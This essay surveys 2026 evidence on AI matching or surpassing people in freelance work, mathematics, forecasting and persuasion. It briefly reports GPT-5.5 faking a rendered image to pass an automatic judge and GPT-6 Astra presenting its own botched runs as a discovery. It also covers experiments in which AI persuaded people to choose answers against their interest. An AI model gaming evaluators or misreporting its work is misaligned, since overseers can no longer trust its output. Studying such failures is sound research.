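The scores in the table depend on how difficult the designers made each test, so 54% in business processes and 98% in mathematics don't show which is closer to the best possible performance. Games and mathematics are at the top and paid work is at the bottom, as Narayanan might expect, but this order doesn't reliably rank tasks by their likeness to chess. The results of Agents' Last Exam can be checked, like those in games and mathematics, yet the best model fails more than half the tasks.

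The Remote Labor Index is more useful here because it compares AI with people doing the same work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth an average of $600 each, in fields including architecture, animation, music and data analysis. An AI system gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

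When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the early increase came from a better set-up, in which the Center gave the models more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise the work before delivery. Still, a gain this large in about 13 months shows that such projects were not beyond the reach of current methods.

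A rising score does not show that machines will pass the best humans, because the index compares them with ordinary paid freelancers. Even if a machine scored 100%, a leading architect might still do better. The score also does not measure how far ahead a machine is, since doing a job slightly better than the freelancer counts the same as doing it brilliantly.

A second professional who was exactly as good as the freelancers wouldn't score 100% on the same projects. If the evaluators judged 40% of the pairs to be equal, the second professional would win half of the rest and score 70%. The score would be 50% with no ties and would rise with more of them. Fable 5.2 scores below 50%. But its score is an average, so it may be far ahead in some kinds of work and fail completely in others.

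The Center for AI Safety found that AI models were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken professionals longer. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music and at testing a game in real time, even where a skilled person could do it quickly.

The index also gives a rare measurement of how much harder improvement becomes without a clear result. The Center built an automatic judge to replace its human evaluators and adjusted it to match their verdicts on older models. On newer models, it accepted far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when people accepted 8.33%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a finished room, while its 3D model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has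 to inspect the 3D model in design software, which is one of the skills the AI workers lack. A system trained on such a judge's verdicts could get better at faking pictures. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, though, so its verdicts still provided some useful signal.

A model can also fail nearly every task while doing most of each one correctly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average, but the organisation would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at those requiring judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced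 nothing. It then reported these empty runs as an important discovery about the models.

Small gains in such scores can eventually have large effects. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 93% per requirement, it will succeed almost half the time. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and the organisation had begun to automate it. On the remaining tasks, even newer models fall short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the standard for employees.

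These results slightly favour Newman's more hopeful scenario. Fable 5.2 more than doubled its predecessor's score on freelance projects, many of which require taste as well as calculation, so models are probably getting better at more than passing tests. The results also support Narayanan's view that unclear goals and hard-to-check work hold machines back, but we can't tell from them whether the effect is permanent.

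### When forecasters expect machines to overtake people

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people at most cognitive work differ by more than 20 years, partly because forecasters ask about different milestones. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, predicted one of the earliest dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

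In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, when they expected AI to beat professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the answers that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
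|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it happens this century) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median, if it happens this century) |

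Passing AI researchers is a narrower task than passing people in every profession, so it should come earlier. A single occupation where AI lags could delay the panel's milestone for years after AI had passed people at nearly everything else. But the difference in milestones doesn't explain the whole gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts far sooner than the panel expects it to beat the 90th percentile, even though beating top experts is harder.

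The panel also answered before the evidence that most influenced the other group was available. In the autumn, METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

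*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he shortened the coding task an AI would have to complete with 80% reliability to qualify, from three years of human work to one. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, as he estimated, this change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

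Others changed their forecasts less in response to the same recent evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development.

The short forecasts depend on AI research being unusually easy for machines to take over, and on its results then spreading to other tasks. AI research resembles a game in some ways, since researchers can run many experiments on computers and measure whether a new model is better. A machine that excelled at this research might find ways to learn the remaining tasks from fewer examples or weaker signals. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better design cannot remove some of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI.

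## Mathematics as a test of the analogy

Mathematics, like Go, gives a clear result, which is the property that matters most for training machines. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, such as the Lean language used in most recent AI work, a program called a proof checker can check each step and accept or reject the proof. But mathematics is also open-ended. A game of Go ends after a few hundred moves, whereas a proof can be any length, may use objects that nobody had defined before, and often raises new questions. Mathematicians are in no danger of running out of room to improve, unlike the best draughts players, who nearly did, although some statements can't be proved or disproved.

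If mathematics follows the course of chess, it will go through three stages. At first, people prove things that machines can't. Then people working with machines do better than either could alone. Finally, people add nothing to what machines can do alone, as had happened in chess by about 2014.

In a column for the French newspaper Les Echos, written between July 2024 and June 2025, the computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux proposed mathematics as the likely next case after Go. He thought machines had so far achieved true "super-intelligence" only in games, but that a proof checker could let them learn mathematics by trial and error too. His evidence was AlphaProof, a program that had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. About two years after that medal, machines were solving problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve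 for decades.

### The record of 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry. By late August AI had also produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with some quantity becoming infinite in a finite time. It can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, estimates that the computing for the 166-page solution cost $15 million or more.

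The results in OpenAI's next release were much cheaper. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from one prompt to one AI agent. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. They report that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. They also count 42% with a complete proof in Lean, while the Xena Project, a blog about formal proof, put the share of papers with checkable code at about 45% in November.

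The release contained some mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after the release. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

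One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been a central open question in theoretical computer science. Many practical problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly, so programmers use methods that get within a guaranteed distance of the best answer. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard method is as hard as solving them exactly.

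*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that an AI system solved another of the Clay Institute's problems on 26 October. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. In papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It found a four-dimensional space that can be matched point for point with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing, but not without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such space, and that the papers describe infinitely many.

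### What the Riemann hypothesis says, and how people checked the proof

The Riemann hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are divisible only by themselves and one. There are 25 primes up to 100, and they become rarer further on. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to any number x:

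Li(x) = ∫ dt / ln t, from 2 to x

Up to a million, the estimate is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. Up to a trillion, the estimate is only about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The hypothesis implies that the error always stays small, and for x above a few thousand it gives this limit:

error < √x × ln x / (8π)

For a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million. People can check cases like these on a computer, but there are infinitely many values of x, so checking can never rule out a much larger error at some larger x.

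The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann found in 1859 that the error depends on a function called zeta. It starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and he extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Each point where zeta equals zero adds a wave to the error. If the real part of that point is a, its wave grows in proportion to x^a. Riemann conjectured that a is exactly ½ for every zero, apart from a well-understood set that has almost no effect. If even one zero had a = ¾, then making x 10,000 times larger would make its wave 1,000 times larger, instead of 100 times.

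Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. The proof also covers a family of related functions that describe, for example, how many primes are one less than a multiple of four. He published it only as about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). His attempt at a written version ran to over 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as quoted in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

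Nobody had to read the code to confirm the result. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had examined it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
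4. The proof doesn't exploit a bug in Lean. Several separately written checkers accepted it too.

This is as clear a result as a win at Go, although it took a day of work by many volunteers to establish it.

### Which stage has mathematics reached?

In August 2026 many mathematicians would have said that people were still ahead. In *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (28 August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They divided the AI results up to then into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to claims that people had been trying to prove. Others applied known techniques where no expert had thought of using them. For example, the answer to the unit distance problem came from algebraic number theory, and the few people who knew enough of that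 subject had no particular reason to work on the problem. None of the results had required an extensive new theory.

Schneier and Rafi linked to posts from the same month by two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Daniel Litt, as support for a less gloomy view of the profession's future. Gowers's post, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked which kinds of work suit language models. Litt called his essay *The End of Mathematics*, but Kasirzadeh quotes him as "broadly optimistic that mathematics will survive and flourish" if mathematicians change their institutions and incentives. Litt's optimism is about the future of the discipline, so it is compatible with machines that prove theorems better than people do.

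Schneier and Rafi's judgement was soon out of date. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution 11 days later, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof 12 weeks later. Their August article had called Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis only an "attempt". They had warned that the gap might not last, and guessed that AI would become capable of real novelty "sooner rather than later". Their narrower claim, that AI had not built a substantial new theory, is harder to assess.

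By September Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem. Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Ken Ono told students at Berkeley that they might be entering "a profession that might not even exist", according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026). These forecasts came from people in shock at the news. What humans contributed to the recent results is better evidence about the present stage.

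| Result | What people did |
|---|---|
| October's 372 problems | Supplied the problems, usually with a single prompt |
| A fast method for minimum spanning trees | Checked, simplified and clarified |
| One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Guided a team of AI agents |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Guided Claude over several months |

The results in the third and second rows appeared within two weeks of each other. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about how often certain algebraic structures occur. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. By contrast, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song described their part in a paper of 23 November as verifying, simplifying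 and clarifying. In a blog post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The paper gives a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method makes no random choices and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, a combination researchers had sought for decades.

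The Riemann proof looks more like the work of a chess team. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also relied heavily on AI for their Navier–Stokes result, released on the day of the Riemann announcement. It is stronger than OpenAI's because the fluid breaks down without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) notes that they followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. They first built an approximate solution numerically, then proved that an exact one lies close to it.

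Mathematics therefore seems to be in the second stage for some of its hardest problems and already in the third for many others, though this is an inference from a handful of cases. Pagano guided the agents, but they may not have needed guidance, and nobody has reported running the same model on the same problem with and without an expert. In chess, by contrast, researchers could compare hundreds of performances by teams with hundreds by engines alone.

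The end of the second stage may also be harder to notice in mathematics than it was in chess. A chess player who overrules a stronger engine can lose the game, but a mathematician's bad suggestion only wastes time, because the checker will still reject a false proof. People will no longer be contributing once their advice stops saving computing time, but they might keep giving it for years without noticing that it doesn't help.

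Machines are also taking over the checking of other people's proofs, which used to be a job for experts. On the day Alpöge announced his result, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had found problems in the proof with the help of AI models.

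### The 3,600 problems without progress

OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 90% of the problems it was given in October. So it couldn't yet solve just any open problem for a few hundred dollars, and mathematicians still had thousands of questions to work on.

But the figure doesn't show that people would have done better. The problems were on the list because no one had solved them, and an expert who spent three hours on each would presumably have made progress on almost none.

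The 9.3% success rate does not reveal a ceiling either. The share of problems a model solves depends on who chose them, and Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. The share also depends on effort. If every problem on the list had the same 9.3% chance of progress on each new run, ten runs would produce progress on about 62% of them. If the model had instead found everything within its reach on the first run, ten runs would still leave it at 9.3%. The October total fits both possibilities, and the truth is probably in between. The Navier–Stokes solution cost at least 15,000 times as much as a typical October result, so OpenAI could have put far more effort into any one problem.

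The evidence suggests that the model's successes extend beyond obscure problems that few people had attempted. Leech and colleagues report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking made by AI. Even if all 500 were on OpenAI's list, that is a success rate of 18%, about twice the rate for the whole list. Important problems are not necessarily harder, but they tend to attract more attempts.

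### Whether theorems are the point

The main objection to treating these results as a win for machines is that proving theorems was never the real aim of mathematics. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Bessis (2026) begins *The fall of the theorem economy* with a later remark by Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." If Thurston is right, theorems are a proxy that mathematicians count because understanding is hard to count. Machines could then beat humans completely at proving theorems without being good at mathematics.

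David Bessis, a former research mathematician, gives an example from his own work. He once generalised the basic rules of a small branch of algebra. The hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem ought to exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. He never doubted the theorem, and the proof then took only a few pages. He didn't submit the paper to a journal, but the definitions later appeared in a 700-page book. He also used one of the definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. That proof made his reputation, but he thinks the profession credited the wrong piece of work.

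Buckmaster had called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) replies that mathematics isn't a game that someone can win by answering questions. It distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which people can grasp and use to make further progress. A proof used to be both, because nobody could write an enormously complicated proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. With AI, a proof can be logical without being intelligible. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof released with it. The theorem holds, but someone who studies the written proof isn't studying the argument that Lean checked.

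A solution that nobody understands might even do harm. In a post on 3 September, five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters had little use for the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem's value lay mostly in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it, and he worried that a solution generated mainly by AI could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances".

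Jaffe and Quinn replied to Thurston in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*. They accepted much of his account but thought he had neglected the reliability of the written record. They discussed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts had quickly believed because of its main ideas. The first version contained a serious gap that took about a year to repair. Mathematicians need to know that a theorem is true as well as why, and machines have become very good at establishing that it is true.

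Given the objection, it doesn't follow from machines proving theorems better than people that they are better at mathematics as a whole. But people may not stay ahead in the other parts of mathematics. That depends partly on whether AI proofs contain new ideas for anyone to understand, and the evidence is mixed.

Most of the major results build on human work. In a post on 8 September, Tao (2026) wrote that the fluid results Alpöge and Buckmaster had just released extended an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Aaronson says everyone agrees that OpenAI's solution also built on that approach. On a first look, Tao thought the Riemann proof used the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory. OpenAI also gave two disproofs of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison,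 2026), one of them follows a programme that Morrison had helped to develop with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich.

This is also how people usually work. Wiles relied on decades of other mathematicians' results, and nobody concludes that he had no ideas of his own. Some experts see new ideas in the machines' proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, said the conjecture's proof contains a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they looked forward to work explaining "the new ideas" in the Riemann proof. Schneier and Rafi's category of counterexamples covers only 78 of October's 372 results, although many of the others may belong in their second category, known techniques in new places.

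The next difficulty is extracting the ideas from a machine proof so that people can understand them. Two days after the Riemann announcement, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page guide to the proof with three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but doesn't yet prove them. So machines are already helping people understand machine proofs, at least in part. Go offers some encouragement, because AlphaGo never explained a move, yet professionals who studied its games and those of its successors became better players.

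Finding the right definitions, which Bessis values most, looks less like Go than proving theorems does. A program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a definition is worth having. Mathematicians learn that over years, as they see whether the definition makes other things easier. Developers might train a machine on a rough substitute, such as how much a new definition shortens the proofs of known theorems, but a shorter proof isn't always clearer. The best evidence that machines can find good definitions would be a machine-invented concept that mathematicians chose to use in their own work. It is too early to know whether the results of autumn 2026 include one.

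## Forecasting, persuasion and long-range strategy

Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting and persuasion as two tasks where they expect machines to gain no real lead over people. They chose forecasting because skill may run out of room to improve. Part of an election's outcome, for example, depends on chance, which no amount of skill can predict. Mathematics is different, because a better mathematician can always find more theorems to prove.

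They made both predictions in April 2025. They wrote that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The full wording is on their website, AI Snake Oil. They argue that these tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that "human performance is essentially near that limit", which the economist Noah Smith quotes in a 2026 Asia Times article.

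### Irreducible error and chaos

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the probability they gave and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q, the score to expect is:

expected score = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Suppose the true chance is 70%. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% expects a score of 0.21, and nobody can expect a lower one. A forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. The first term of the formula, 0.21, is the irreducible error, and skill can reduce only the second term.

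Near the limit, a real lead is also hard to detect. Being wrong by ten percentage points on every question worsens a forecaster's average score by only 0.01, while luck can change the score on any one question by much more. The better forecaster would have to answer about 340 questions like this one before we could be reasonably confident that the lead wasn't luck.

The "true chance" depends on what information the forecaster has. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who knows only that fact should say 30% every morning and expect a score of 0.21. Suppose a radar image then separates the quarter of days with a 90% chance of rain from the rest, which have a 10% chance. The expected score falls to 0.09, which even a cleverer forecaster could not expect without the radar. So a machine can't get below the irreducible error by reasoning better from the same facts, but it may be able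 to collect more facts.

Chaos limits the benefit of better measurements. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 20 days of foresight, because the smaller errors return to the original size after about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024). Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days, and physics limits how precise measurements can become.

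### Machines against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the other half from data such as stock prices. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). By early 2026 the gap was 0.017, according to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected that it would close around November.

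The gap closed sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, built by Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) had earlier reported the same kind of tie on ForecastBench. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that no claim of parity had yet ruled out luck or leakage, where a system finds the answer online because the event has already happened. The July result avoids most of the leakage problem because the systems had to forecast events that hadn't happened yet.

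The human side of the comparison is weaker. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions that the AI systems answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although teams consistently do better than individuals. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

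On the market questions, each forecaster also saw a recent market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested whether any of them improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price shown. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of entries tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. ForecastBench's own test models depended heavily on the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores about 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by copying it.

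Some of the error in market prices is reducible. Dominus also found that prices ten days newer had an average Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. Ten days of news removed about 9% of the error, so at least that much of it came from missing information. A forecaster who could find some of that information early would beat the older price.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions in the same months. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

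| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions in spring, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. In summer the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Judging by the reported p-value, the bots could have been anywhere from about six points worse than the professionals to six points better. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring.

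These tournaments nearly meet the terms of the prediction. The people are trained and work as a team, at least in the sense that Metaculus combines their forecasts. They also have tools, since de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis. The main mismatch is that the questions extend well beyond geopolitics, to topics such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. So far the prediction holds, because the bots have matched the human forecasters but not outperformed them.

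But we would also see a tie if machines were in the middle of overtaking people. If irreducible error limits both teams, the bots' score should stay near zero. If not, it should become clearly positive within a few seasons. In a looser contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, bots held five of the top ten places in August, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, says such results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

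His account of how the bots work suggests that neither they nor the professionals have reached the limit. In half an hour, an AI can do research that would take him a week. One bot read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board. Yet bots can't open some web pages that people read easily, and they sometimes misapply probability. If the bots tie with the professionals while each group misses information that the other has, a forecaster with all of that information should beat both.

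Forecasts of AI progress also suggest that people have not reached the limit of forecasting skill. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. One surprise proves little, because 5% events do happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are not random, and forecasters could remove them by adjusting their predictions.

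### Persuasion

Early comparisons of human and AI persuaders gave conflicting results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to context. One of the clearer results came from a debate experiment with 900 people, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. The same review covers a much larger trial, with 76,977 participants and 19 AI models, but on political issues, and changing your mind about a policy doesn't normally mean acting against your own interest.

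Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran the best test of that part of the prediction in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people online, most of whom took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with the quiz taker and argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong on about half the questions. Human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded.

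When Claude tried to persuade quiz takers to choose a wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human tried. Liu and colleagues assigned the persuaders at random, so the ten-point difference isn't explained by people who would have got the questions wrong anyway. Each wrong answer cost the quiz taker money, so Claude was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act unknowingly against their own interest, as most victims of fraud do.

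This still doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders had no special training and the stakes were small. Claude also became less persuasive over the course of the quiz, while the humans did not. Someone who deals with a dishonest AI for months might learn to distrust it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against trained human opponents. Across four experiments, AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a persuader, usually for about 14 minutes. The human persuaders included elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters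 chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point. Go professionals improved a great deal by studying programs, but the debaters' gain from coaching was too small to be statistically significant. None of the 275 people tested had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

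The AI was more persuasive because it could supply more information. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it was exactly as persuasive as the best people, the coached debaters.

Narayanan and Kapoor attributed machines' victory in chess to a decisive advantage in speed, which they thought would rarely help in other tasks. In these conversations, speed was enough to give the AI a lead. That lead may be smaller in speech, because an AI can't usefully talk faster than people can listen, and a debater speaking at a typical 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 words in 95 seconds.

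In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Donating costs money, but people who want to help children aren't acting against their own interest in the sense that matters for fraud. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested trained persuaders without a conflict of interest. Liu and colleagues did test self-interest, but without trained persuaders, so the prediction about persuasion strictly remains untested. But because the AI won both times, a sceptic might want to see a trial that combines the two before betting on that prediction.

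### Barak and Edelman's argument about strategy

Running a company or a country requires both forecasting and persuasion, often over many years. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that AI will have much less of an advantage there than in chess. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI may become far better than people at processing information.
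2. The further ahead a plan reaches, and the more people it involves, the more its outcome depends on events that nobody can predict.
3. Beyond some point, therefore, extra skill brings little benefit, and a sophisticated plan does no better than a simple rule.
4. People will have short-range AI to help them, meaning systems that produce work such as a program or a bridge design, which others can evaluate as soon as it is finished.
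5. An AI that makes long-range plans will therefore have no overwhelming advantage over people with short-range AI.

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies that both use AI engineers, one led by a human chief executive with AI advisers and the other by an AI chief executive. An adviser can explain a recommendation in terms of a goal such as market share, and the human can check whether it works. The AI chief executive may instead choose a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, where the only explanation is an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such plans would succeed in an unpredictable world, and they doubt that a board would follow them blindly.

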